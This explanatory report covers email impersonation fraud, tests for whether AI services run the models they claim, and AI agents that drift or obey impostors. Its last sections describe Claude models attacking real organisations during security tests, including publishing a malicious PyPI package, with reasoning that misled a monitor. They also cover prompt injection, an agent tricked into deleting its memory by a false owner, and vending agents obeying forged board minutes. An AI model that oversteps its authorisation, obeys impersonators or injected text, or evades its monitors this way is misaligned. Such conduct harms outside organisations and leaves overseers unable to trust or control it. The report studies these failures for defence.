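Cidon and colleagues assumed that attackers send such emails to only a few people, to avoid filters that look for mass mailings. But Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails between 3 and 5 August in one recent campaign, which tried to get companies' accounts departments to pay an invoice of nearly $50,000. In the emails, the company's chief executive or another top manager seemed to approve the invoice.

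The invoice was supposedly for an annual subscription to ServiceNow, a real software company. A forged conversation below it showed the executive and ServiceNow's president discussing the purchase, which could reassure a careful clerk who wondered whether anyone had really ordered the software.

In the forged email conversation, the executive wanted the invoice to go straight to the accounts department, with "no need to copy me", yet the invoice arrived from the executive. A clerk could notice this contradiction in the content without technical knowledge. The supposedly forwarded messages had no dates, and replies went to a domain that the criminals had registered only on 31 July. Long explanatory comments in the emails' code suggested that AI had helped to write the template, but Microsoft does not say how much of the text AI wrote.

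Microsoft could also see that the invoice numbers and the story were largely the same from company to company, which a clerk at any one company could not. Automation lets criminals tailor an email to thousands of firms, but reusing a template makes the emails easier for a large operator to recognise.

In its account, Microsoft doesn't report how many companies paid or how many genuine invoices its filters blocked. It removed some of the emails only after delivery, so its first checks had let those through.

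### Phone calls and payments

Google introduced Scam Detection on its Pixel phones in 2024. An AI model on the phone analyzes calls as they happen and warns the user if a conversation resembles a known scam, for example if the caller demands payment in gift cards. The feature is off by default and does not run on calls from saved contacts.

This software learns what scams sound like, whereas COMPA and IdentityMailer learn what a particular person normally does. It needs no history of the caller, so it can help someone who has never spoken to the real person. But it has no record of how Martin normally behaves, and a request for tax forms might not resemble the scams it has learned. If the criminal made the call appear to come from Martin's saved number, the software would not run.

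Language models that process emails or transcripts could detect a wider range of requests than a list of phrases can. They might have flagged the gift-card request as suspicious even without an earlier example. But a model given only one message can't determine whether the request is unusual for Martin.

In 2020, British banks introduced Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. This check would probably expose a criminal who claimed to be ServiceNow but gave an account in a private person's name. It fails if the account has a plausible company name, or if the person impersonating the executive has already explained the mismatch.

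A bank can also build a profile of a firm's payments, including which accounts it has paid before, how much it usually pays and when. The bank doesn't know why the firm is paying, so a first payment to a real supplier may look just like a fraud. Since October 2024, British rules have let banks hold suspicious payments for up to 72 hours longer, which gives them time to ask. These checks would not help Ana, because Martin's impostor wants documents.

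### Whether AI can write like Martin

People imitated each other's writing long before AI. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists later found that she had used them for a different grammatical purpose than he did.

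Zeng and Nini tested whether a language model does better. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in that person's style. They then compared the result with the person's genuine writing using six authorship tests, which assess whether the same person wrote two texts. The tests rejected most of the imitations, and elaborate instructions worked no better than a one-sentence instruction. The results were least certain for emails, and those from one of the six tests were often close to inconclusive.

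One likely reason is that people repeat themselves. The real authors kept returning to their favourite words and phrases, while the imitations used a more varied vocabulary. On the Enron emails, one test rejected 69% more of the imitations than of genuine emails by other people. Even if it rejected every imitation, it rejected at most 59% of the other people's emails. It was therefore poor at telling Enron employees apart but good at detecting GPT-4o's imitations. Zeng and Nini suggest that some of the tests may in effect be detecting AI-written text.

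*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models from late 2025, all newer than GPT-4o, on 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles. Each model read three of a person's reviews, then imitated that person in a review of a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if an authorship test placed it within a fixed distance of the person's real reviews. That distance was chosen to separate pairs of reviews by the same person from pairs by different people.

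| Model | Successful imitations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini succeeded largely by copying. Under each of two sets of instructions, its reviews contained about 700 sentences copied word for word from the samples, even though one set told it not to copy. The researchers found only 58 such repetitions when they compared each person's own reviews with one another. Gupta and Ishihara therefore don't consider Gemini's result genuine imitation of style. Copying would still work for a fraudster, because sentences copied from Martin sound like him. But a filter with access to his sent mail could search for copied sentences, and Martin is unlikely to have written a request for sixty tax forms that the fraudster could reuse.

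*Catch Me If You Can?*, a 2025 study of everyday authors, also found that models struggle to imitate personal style from samples. According to Gupta and Ishihara's summary, the models did better with emails and news articles than with blogs and forum posts. None of these three tests used a model specially trained on the target's writing, which a criminal with a stolen mailbox could try. Gupta and Ishihara also cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks, using freely available models, fooled authorship tests up to 78% of the time.

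So checking writing style still offers some protection against a criminal who pastes a few emails into a chatbot, but probably much less against a determined one. It offers almost none when the message is "Are you at your desk?", because five or six words are too few to test for style. About 12% of the attacks that Cidon and colleagues sampled began with a message like this and left the request for later.

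### When Martin uses AI too

Genuine senders who write with AI could weaken style profiles sooner than better imitation does. A test that mainly detects machine-written text will also flag the real Martin whenever he has a language model draft his emails.

Suppose a style test flags 90% of AI-written emails and 5% of those Martin writes himself. If all impostors use AI and Martin never does, the test is 18 times as likely to flag an impostor's email as one of Martin's. If Martin uses AI for 30% of his emails, the test flags about 31% of all his emails, and this likelihood ratio falls to about 3.

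The filter could learn from Martin's new emails and treat the AI's style as his. That would reduce false alarms, but an impostor using the same model would also fit the profile better. Recipients, sending times and devices don't have this problem as long as Martin still decides when and to whom he writes. If an AI agent takes over these decisions too, the filter will have to learn the agent's habits.

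### What operators' figures leave out

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft recorded 10.7 million business email compromise attacks in the first quarter of 2026, with more than 3 million in February and more than 4 million in March. The count includes only attacks that Microsoft recognised, so a better filter would raise it even if criminals sent no more emails. If each email counts as one attack, a single campaign as large as the one in August could also account for the whole increase.

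Companies that sell protection have reasons to choose figures that make the danger look large. Rowe (2026), in *Employee Impersonations Hit 53% of Companies Last Year*, reports a survey of 1,138 security and fraud managers by Outtake, one such company. The 53% is the share of companies that said they had experienced an impersonation, successful or not. A second figure, 47%, combines "confirmed or suspected" uses of synthetic media. A buyer can't tell from either figure how many fakes a product would miss. Abnormal AI's *How Identity-Based Attacks Bypass Email Spam Filtering* (2026) argues that flawless AI-written text defeats filters that look for bad grammar. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how well Abnormal AI's own behavioural filter works.

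Published error rates also go out of date as criminals adapt. An early version of BEC-Guard looked for words on a list of suspicious terms, which its designers had to update every day. They replaced the list with software that learns the wording from labelled attacks, but it still needs regular retraining. They also check customers' reports by hand before using them, in case a criminal submits false ones to mislead the filter.

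A patient criminal could change the profile instead. Cidon and colleagues describe how someone might send a firm hundreds of harmless emails under an employee's name until the filter accepted the new address as normal, and then ask for money. They had never seen anyone use an address more than 20 times to impersonate an employee, and expected the extra work to make the fraud less profitable. Language models have since made such emails very easy to write.

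## Testing whether an AI service runs the model it claims

Suppose Ana's firm pays an online service to screen its email with a powerful AI model. The firm sends each email to the service and gets back a verdict, but it can't see which model produced the verdict because the model runs on the provider's computers. The provider could save money by running a smaller model, or a compressed copy of the right one, for some or all of the requests.

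An AI service can put a false model name on an invoice as easily as a caller can give a false name. Behaviour is harder to fake, because a small model would have to answer like a large one whatever the customer asked. Most tests therefore look for patterns across many answers, much as an email filter learns how a sender writes. Unlike Ana on the phone, the firm can ask the same question hundreds of times, and it can often put that question to a copy of the model that it knows is genuine.

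### Asking a model its name

Asking a model "What model are you?" works badly as a test. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, found that few models gave their correct name and many gave a wrong one. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was OpenAI's GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named Google's DeepMind. Such errors usually happen because developers train models on text generated by other companies' models. A provider can also supply a false name in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a user's message.

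In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 newer models also named a developer other than their own, most often OpenAI. Whether a model names the right developer is therefore weak evidence of whether the service runs the model it claims.

A wrong name can still help identify a model if the model gives it consistently. The larger Phi-3-medium correctly calls itself Phi, so a customer who has paid for it and gets the answer "GPT-4" has some reason to suspect that the service is running the smaller model. The customer should check whether the answer matches the genuine model's, even if the genuine model's answer is false.

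### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The customer collects answers to the same questions from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, measures the distance between the two sets, and estimates how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

In an invented example, the firm asks each of them 20 times to pick blue or green:

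| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | 16 | 4 |
| Service | 8 | 12 |

Two different answers drawn at random from the trusted copy's 20 match with a probability of 0.663. Two from the service match with a probability of 0.495, and one from each with a probability of 0.440. The distance is the sum of the first two figures minus twice the third:

0.663 + 0.495 − 2 × 0.440 = 0.278.

If the same model had produced both sets, the distance would be close to zero on average, but random variation could make it larger. To see how much larger, the firm mixes all 40 answers, splits them randomly into two groups of 20 and recalculates the distance. If it does this thousands of times, about 2.2% of the shuffles give a distance of at least 0.278. The service would therefore fail a test that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm but pass one that accepts only 1%.

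The 2.2% is not the probability that the provider is honest, which also depends on the base rate of dishonest providers.

Longer answers are rarely identical, so Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test counts the positions where two answers have the same character or word fragment. They asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, ten times each on average. In half of the trial conditions, the test detected compressed or watermarked models at least 77% of the time. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as AI-written.) The test nearly always detected when one model had been replaced by another, but it missed about a quarter of the swaps between some closely related models.

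They then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies in the summer of 2024. All offered Llama models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) Meta publishes, so the researchers could run trusted copies themselves. They flagged 11 of the 31 services, using a threshold strict enough that they would expect fewer than one flag by chance.

A flag indicates only that the answers differ, not why they do. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the original about as much as a completely different model would, but its answers were also unusually repetitive, so the company may have run the right model with unusual settings. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. According to the paper, no provider saw the results before publication.

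*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions much like the one about colours. When asked to pick a number at random, models favour certain numbers, which differ from model to model. The researchers asked a service five such questions 50 times each and compared the counts with 5,000 stored answers from a trusted source. For four models they examined closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time when the service ran either the genuine model or one of 15 others.

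### Fingerprints from eight questions

Model equality testing can show that a service differs from the model it advertises, but it doesn't identify the substitute. Pasquini and colleagues designed LLMmap to identify it. LLMmap sends the service eight questions, chosen because different models answer them differently while each model answers consistently whatever its system prompt. The questions include "Who created you?", requests that a model should refuse, and sentences that mix languages. A classifier then matches the answers to a known model.

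LLMmap identified the right model among 42 candidates 95.3% of the time. Its accuracy was 81.2% for models that researchers left out of its training and added to its database later. It has more trouble with models adapted from one another. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), LLMmap ranked the right parent model first for only 5 of 22 adapted models.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used LLMmap to investigate "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of models that are expensive or unavailable in some countries. They found 17 resellers, which 187 research papers had used. They tested eight models from each of three resellers, and 11 of the 24 (46%) had the fingerprint of a different model. The "GPT-5" from two resellers looked like GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

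The researchers checked their method on six services they set up themselves, three honest and three dishonest. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones in 3% of trials and missed the dishonest ones in 5%, so a mismatch is about 32 times as likely from a dishonest service as from an honest one. At a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 11 mismatches should be an error.

Some of the 11 are hard to explain as cheating. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini looked like GPT-5. A provider trying to save money would not substitute a larger model, so either the resellers sent some requests to the wrong model by accident or LLMmap is less accurate on real services than in the controlled trials. The matches with GLM-4-9B are more convincing evidence of cheating because the substitute is much cheaper and the same match appeared at two resellers.

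A correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee normal performance either. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three resellers, yet it answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers ran the real model but reduced how much it reasoned before answering. A firm that wants to catch fraud should therefore also test the service on emails it already knows to be fraudulent or genuine.

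A low price is weak evidence that a service is running a fake model. *free tokens for sale*, from the identity-security company Okta, describes a reseller called Poison Claude that charges 5% to 15% of the official price for Anthropic's models. The reseller attributes its discount to bonus credits on accounts it buys. Customers can't see which account handles a request, but the credits would explain the low price without a fake model.

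### Honest providers that fail the tests

Providers can change a model's answers without replacing the model. They may add a system prompt, discourage repetition or alter the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training and compression among the changes made to models in service. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so reference answers collected a month earlier may no longer match the genuine model's.

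The reshuffling step accounts for random variation between answers, but not for a difference in settings. Repeating the test doesn't help, because a hidden system prompt will produce the same false alarm every time.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured how often this happens. They gave each of five small models three different system prompts and compared its answers with those it gave without one. The models themselves never changed, so every flag was a false alarm:

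| Test | What it compares | False alarms in 15 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Characters or word fragments | 10 |
| Rank-based test | How likely the trusted model was to write the answer | 8 |
| LLMmap, adapted | Numerical summaries of the answers | 3 |
| AgentProv | Which tool the model chooses | 1 |

A system prompt consisting of a single space made three of the five models fail model equality testing. AgentProv, the researchers' own test, offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which one it picks. A system prompt can easily change a model's wording without changing this choice. In another experiment, AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 different models.

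The tests also gave different results for nine real services. Model equality testing flagged eight of them, the rank-based test seven and AgentProv two. Five of the nine reported processing more input than the researchers had sent, which suggests a hidden system prompt, and model equality testing flagged all five. Wang and colleagues think many of these flags were false alarms, but AgentProv may also be less sensitive to small changes such as compression. Nobody outside the companies knows what the services were running.

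*CertClaim* (2026) makes the same objection to comparing a service with a single reference configuration. An approved variant of a model can look more like another model than like the original, and an unapproved copy adapted from the original can look genuine.

### Providers that cheat only some of the time

A dishonest provider can make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. In the colour example, the genuine model picks blue 80% of the time and the substitute 40%. If the provider replaced every answer, the firm would need about 22 answers from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the substitution at the 5% threshold. If it replaced a quarter of them, the share of blue would fall to 70%, and the firm would need about 290 from each side.

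When Wang and colleagues replaced some of GPT-4o's answers with GPT-4o-mini's, AgentProv detected the substitution if 60% of the answers were replaced but not if 50% were. They argue that a provider gains less from cheating if it must still run the genuine model that often, but replacing half of the answers would still save a lot of money.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to detect mixing while allowing for innocent changes of settings. The customer runs the claimed model on their own computer to calculate how improbable each of the service's answers would be from that model. Changing the temperature makes all the answers somewhat more or less improbable, so the test first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the answers that remain extremely improbable. The threshold, between five and eight such answers out of 200, comes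 from running the genuine model under many legitimate settings.

The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 services that appeared honest. When one answer in ten came from a substitute model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. In the short-answer trials, model equality testing and the rank-based test detected none of this mixing after the researchers raised both tests' thresholds to allow for the same legitimate settings.

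API-TAIL also has limits. In one of the 16 combinations, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, and the test almost never detected it. In 79% of tests with short answers and 99% of those with long ones, it flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt. When the researchers left settings that discourage repetition out of those treated as legitimate, the test wrongly flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time.

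A provider could also recognise the test questions and use the genuine model only for those. LLMmap's strange questions would be easy to spot, but API-TAIL can use ordinary requests. Will Cai, Tianneng Shi and colleagues examined randomised and other forms of substitution in 2025. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) cites their work as finding that tests based only on answers or style often fail against realistic methods of substitution.

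Like Ana's verification question, a test question works best if the impostor has not seen it before. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's choices in 48 of their test situations. The small model passed on those 48 but failed on 12 new ones.

### Evidence beyond the text

A customer can sometimes check a model without relying on what its answers say. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), then picks one. If the service reveals these probabilities, a customer can see small changes in them that might not affect the chosen token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that could detect a single step of additional training from one token of output per request, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But many services don't reveal token probabilities,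 and a test this sensitive will also detect harmless updates.

Another method is to reproduce particular answers using a shared random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this with testing whether answers are typical of a model. A customer who has the model's weights and the seed can generate the answer again and compare the two. This requires the provider's cooperation, and small numerical differences between computers complicate the comparison.

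Hardware attestation comes closest to forensic analysis of a recording, because it doesn't depend on the model's answers. The provider runs the model in a protected part of a processor, which computes a digital fingerprint of the software and weights loaded there. The processor signs this fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer installed, and the customer compares it with the one published for the genuine model. The provider therefore can't pass by imitating the genuine model's answers. Cai and colleagues evaluated this approach as a way to verify models.

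| Method | What the customer needs | Cost of one test |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | A trusted copy | Under $1 in 2024 |
| Repeated simple choices | Trusted access to the model, such as the official service | $0.003 to $0.048, plus up to $0.96 once for reference answers |
| LLMmap | Stored fingerprints of likely models | Eight requests |
| API-TAIL | The model's weights | Under $0.16, plus two to eight minutes on a graphics processor |
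| Token probabilities | A service that reveals them | One token of output per request |
| Hardware attestation | A provider with suitable hardware that agrees to use it | Paid mainly by the provider |

Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need to trust the chip's manufacturer, but Gao, Liang and Guestrin cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one output of a small image-recognition model.

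Attestation is most useful for models with published weights, because anyone can compute the correct fingerprint. For a secret model, the customer has to rely on the developer to publish the fingerprint. If the developer also runs the service, the customer has no independent fingerprint to compare against and can only tell whether the model has changed since an earlier date. Attestation also covers only what the processor measures, which may not include the system prompt. A genuine model whose character shifts during a conversation would still pass, as would an agent that someone has hijacked.

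## AI agents that act out of character or obey an impostor

Suppose Ana's firm turns its email screener into an AI agent by letting the model answer emails, open files and pay invoices. Even if the firm is running the model it pays for, it could still lose the tax forms. The agent's behaviour might change during a long conversation, it might obey an instruction hidden in a document, or someone might write to it in Martin's name.

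### Finding a character in a model's internal activity

A language model learns from text written by all kinds of people and can imitate many of them. Its developers then train it to play one character, a helpful assistant. Researchers can check whether it is still playing that character by reading what it writes or by measuring its activations, the thousands of numbers it computes internally for each token.

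In 2025, researchers at Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) and elsewhere introduced persona vectors, which measure a single trait from a model's activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary words, such as a tendency to flatter. Software collects some answers that show the trait and some that don't, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a direction, and the further a new answer's activations lie along it, the more of the trait the answer should show. Developers can use this direction to monitor a model, or shift the model's activations the opposite way to suppress the trait.

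Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended the method from traits to whole characters. They had three open models play 275 roles and answer 240 questions in each role, under five sets of instructions. After removing answers in which the model had not taken on the role, they averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the main difference between roles ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to practical ones such as reviewers and consultants. The models' ordinary answers lay near the practical end. The researchers define the assistant axis as the direction from the average activation across roles to the average activation for ordinary answers.

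In an invented example, a model has two activations instead of thousands. They average (7, 5) in ordinary answers and (4, 1) across the roles. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives an axis of (0.6, 0.8). Ordinary answers average 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 5 = 8.2 on this axis, and the roles average 3.2. A new answer with activations of (5, 2) is at 4.6, so the model has moved most of the way towards playing a role.

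A model's position on the axis also influences what it does. Lu and colleagues told Alibaba's Qwen 3 to act as a software debugger and asked its name. It said it was Qwen. After they pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

### Conversations that cause drift

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another AI model playing the user. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. In one conversation, a model that had drifted eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

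The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous answer. Drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on a gradual weakening of the model's character. Invoices should cause little drift, since practical, well-defined requests kept the models in character.

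The researchers also tested whether drift leads to harm. They used 2,750 opening exchanges to move the models to different points on the axis, then asked harmful questions. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. A model playing an angel and one playing a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Unusual behaviour is often harmless, so an alarm based on the axis would raise false alarms, as does a filter that flags Martin's new phone.

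A method called activation capping corrects drift as it happens. It sets a minimum position on the axis and changes the activations only if an answer falls below it:

new activations = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

Here h is the activations, v the axis, h·v the position and τ the minimum. With a minimum of 7, the answer at 4.6 is 2.4 too low, so capping changes its activations from (5, 2) to (6.44, 3.92), which moves it to 7. In two models, capping removed nearly 60% of the harmful answers that people can get by assigning a model a role, with no loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the settings based on results from these same tests, so capping may work less well on new material.

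The axis measures how much a model behaves like an assistant, not whom it is assisting. An agent that sends sixty tax forms to an impostor might therefore stay at the assistant end throughout.

### Models that explained away signs of the real internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of text on a target computer. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a wider search of 481 million found no others.

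In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, it repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. It also treated the real security scanners that installed its package as part of the exercise.

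Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in its reasoning after only 1% of its actions. The gap is probably due in part to Anthropic asking the copies directly, just as people recognise more fake speeches when a researcher asks about fakes. But the original model did not simply overlook the question, since after 72% of its actions it described the evidence in its reasoning as part of the simulation, much as victims of fake executives attribute everything odd to a secret takeover.

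Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) was the company's first account of the incidents. At the time, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it considered this too strong a conclusion to draw from what the models said they believed.

The company could test the explanation by editing a transcript and letting the model continue from there, which nobody can do with a human victim. Adding signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package raised the share of replays in which its reasoning acknowledged that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. Telling it bluntly that it had reached the live internet did stop it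 from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated route.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, recognised that the company was real, and assumed that it was part of the exercise. Anthropic tested which kinds of information would stop it:

| Information added to the transcript | Replays with any action against the company |
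|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence about permission therefore mattered far more than evidence that the company was real. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorisation, the model said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it did not. As in the interviews with students about cheating, asking for an explanation worked better than asking for a yes or no. But the second question was also leading, and Anthropic found that wording affected the models' replies.

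In a third incident, an unreleased research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original transcript alone would have made the model seem much more cautious than it was.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet in a test where the institute had deliberately given it access.

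### Reading internal activity or judging the output

A model's stated reasoning may differ from what its activations show, so Anthropic looked at both. One tool describes activations in ordinary language. In its reasoning for 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, but for 44 of those actions (19%), the tool's description suggested that the surroundings were real. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool would produce the same description in a genuine simulation, and its descriptions sometimes contain fabrications.

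A second tool detected activations associated with words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in passages that described the surroundings as simulated, and at 8.2% in comparison passages. The ratio is only 1.4, about as weak as people's suspicion of a fake speech when they read its transcript. Anthropic considers both results weak evidence of hidden doubt. It trusts the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions more, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

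Written reasoning can mislead a reader, though. Anthropic tested a monitor, another AI model that reviews an agent's work afterwards. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the agent's actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The bank's back office may have had the same advantage when it stopped a payment, because it had not spoken to the false executive.

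A monitor sometimes needs to see the reasoning. The monitor caught the research model's break-in only because that model wrote about the harm it had done. A firm could run a monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if the results differ. The firm usually can't check activations, because companies that sell access to closed models seldom reveal them.

### Checking whether each action serves the task

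Prompt injection means placing text in material an AI reads so that the AI mistakes it for an instruction. Suppose Ana asks an AI agent to pay an invoice, and the invoice contains an instruction to email the firm's tax forms to an outside address. The agent could still be acting as a helpful assistant while helping the person who wrote that instruction.

*The Task Shield* (2024) proposes checking whether each instruction the agent encounters, and each action it plans, contributes to what the user asked for. Emailing tax forms does not help to pay an invoice, so the check would stop it. The check automates the search for content cues, and it has an advantage over Ana on the phone because it has a definite request to compare against. LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards that Meta released in 2025, includes a similar check that reads the agent's reasoning for signs that its goal has changed.

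Task Shield's developers report good protection with little loss of usefulness, but they tested it on one collection of simulated tasks and one family of models. A language model makes the judgments, so a weaker model may make worse ones. The developers also warn that attackers could adapt to the check.

The 2026 incidents provide a harder test. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier examines each proposed action before the agent carries it out. It looks for dangerous actions that the user may not have wanted, which is broader than looking for injected instructions. Anthropic ran the classifier on the transcripts to see what it would have blocked:

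| Model | Actions that auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% |
| Research model | 7% |

The actions counted include harmless ones, so these percentages are not hit rates. The research model's figure may be low because its attack looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier's instructions allowed. Phishing emails that fit an employee's normal work succeed for a similar reason.

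The transcripts give no false-alarm rate for everyday work. Anthropic does not use the classifier in security tests, because it would flag too much there. Separate classifiers for hacking flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the models reached the internet. Those early alarms correctly identified hacking but would have stopped an exercise that Anthropic had asked for.

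Even a low false-alarm rate becomes a problem over a long task. If a check wrongly blocks one legitimate action in 100, and its errors are independent, about 39% of legitimate 50-action tasks will trigger at least one false alarm. Auto mode lets the agent try something else after a block and asks the user only after three blocks in a row. Under the same assumptions, the chance that three given legitimate actions in a row are all blocked is one in a million. In practice, false alarms would cluster, because an unusual but legitimate task would trigger them repeatedly.

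These checks depend on knowing whose task it is. If the false Martin persuades the agent that he is its principal (a person or organisation whose instructions it is meant to follow), emailing the tax forms becomes the task, and every action that helps send them will pass the check. *TAMAS* (2025), a collection of tests for groups of AI agents, treats impersonation separately from prompt injection. Its impersonation tests add a false claim of authority, such as "As requested by the admin", to the user's own request.

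### A false owner in a new conversation

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to mislead six AI agents. Each agent had an owner, its own email account and long-term memory files. The agents could run programs and talked to people on Discord, a chat service.

One researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for other people's private information. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID number had not changed, and refused again.

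The researcher next opened a private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and accepted the researcher as Chris. It followed the researcher's instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings and to hand over administrative control.

In the first channel, a channel cue, the ID number, exposed the impostor. In the second, Ash could have checked the same ID number but relied on the name and tone. The content cue was also much stronger there, since an owner would rarely ask an agent to erase everything it knows, but Ash still did not check.

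Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's ID number in the agent's permanent instructions. This is like giving Ana a number for Martin that did not come from the caller. The ID would work on Discord, but the agent would need another reliable identifier for email and every other service it uses.

The study can't show how often agents make this mistake, because the researchers were looking for failures and did not count attempts. They also report successes, including one in which an agent identified a researcher's requests to another agent as manipulation, and the two agents agreed on a safety policy.

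### The vending machine and the forged board minutes

In late 2025, the Wall Street Journal let an AI agent called Claudius, a customised version of Claude, run a vending machine in its newsroom. Nearly 70 journalists could talk to it. In the Journal's account, republished by To Vima, one of them accused Claudius of breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging. The rule was fake, but Claudius cut all its prices to zero.

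Anthropic then switched to a newer model and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to supervise Claudius. For a while, Claudius refused requests for lower prices. Then a reporter, Katherine Long, gave it a forged document in which the business's purpose was to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the Journal's staff. She also supplied forged minutes in which a board suspended Seymour's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who eventually accepted it, and everything became free again.

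Seymour's job was to make a profit, so it had good reason to doubt a board that banned profit. It could have contacted Anthropic or its partner Andon Labs, which had set up the business, but it discussed the matter with Claudius instead. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), about similar machines in the company's own offices, points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. Seymour's agreement therefore added little evidence, as did the extra colleagues on the Arup video call.

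In Anthropic's office, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the new chief executive. Claudius accepted the claim, then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that a human employee called Mihir had won the job. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from training to be helpful. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the newsroom failure happened because the long message history had made it harder for the model to keep track of its goals. They also said the model had fewer safeguards than the version customers use.

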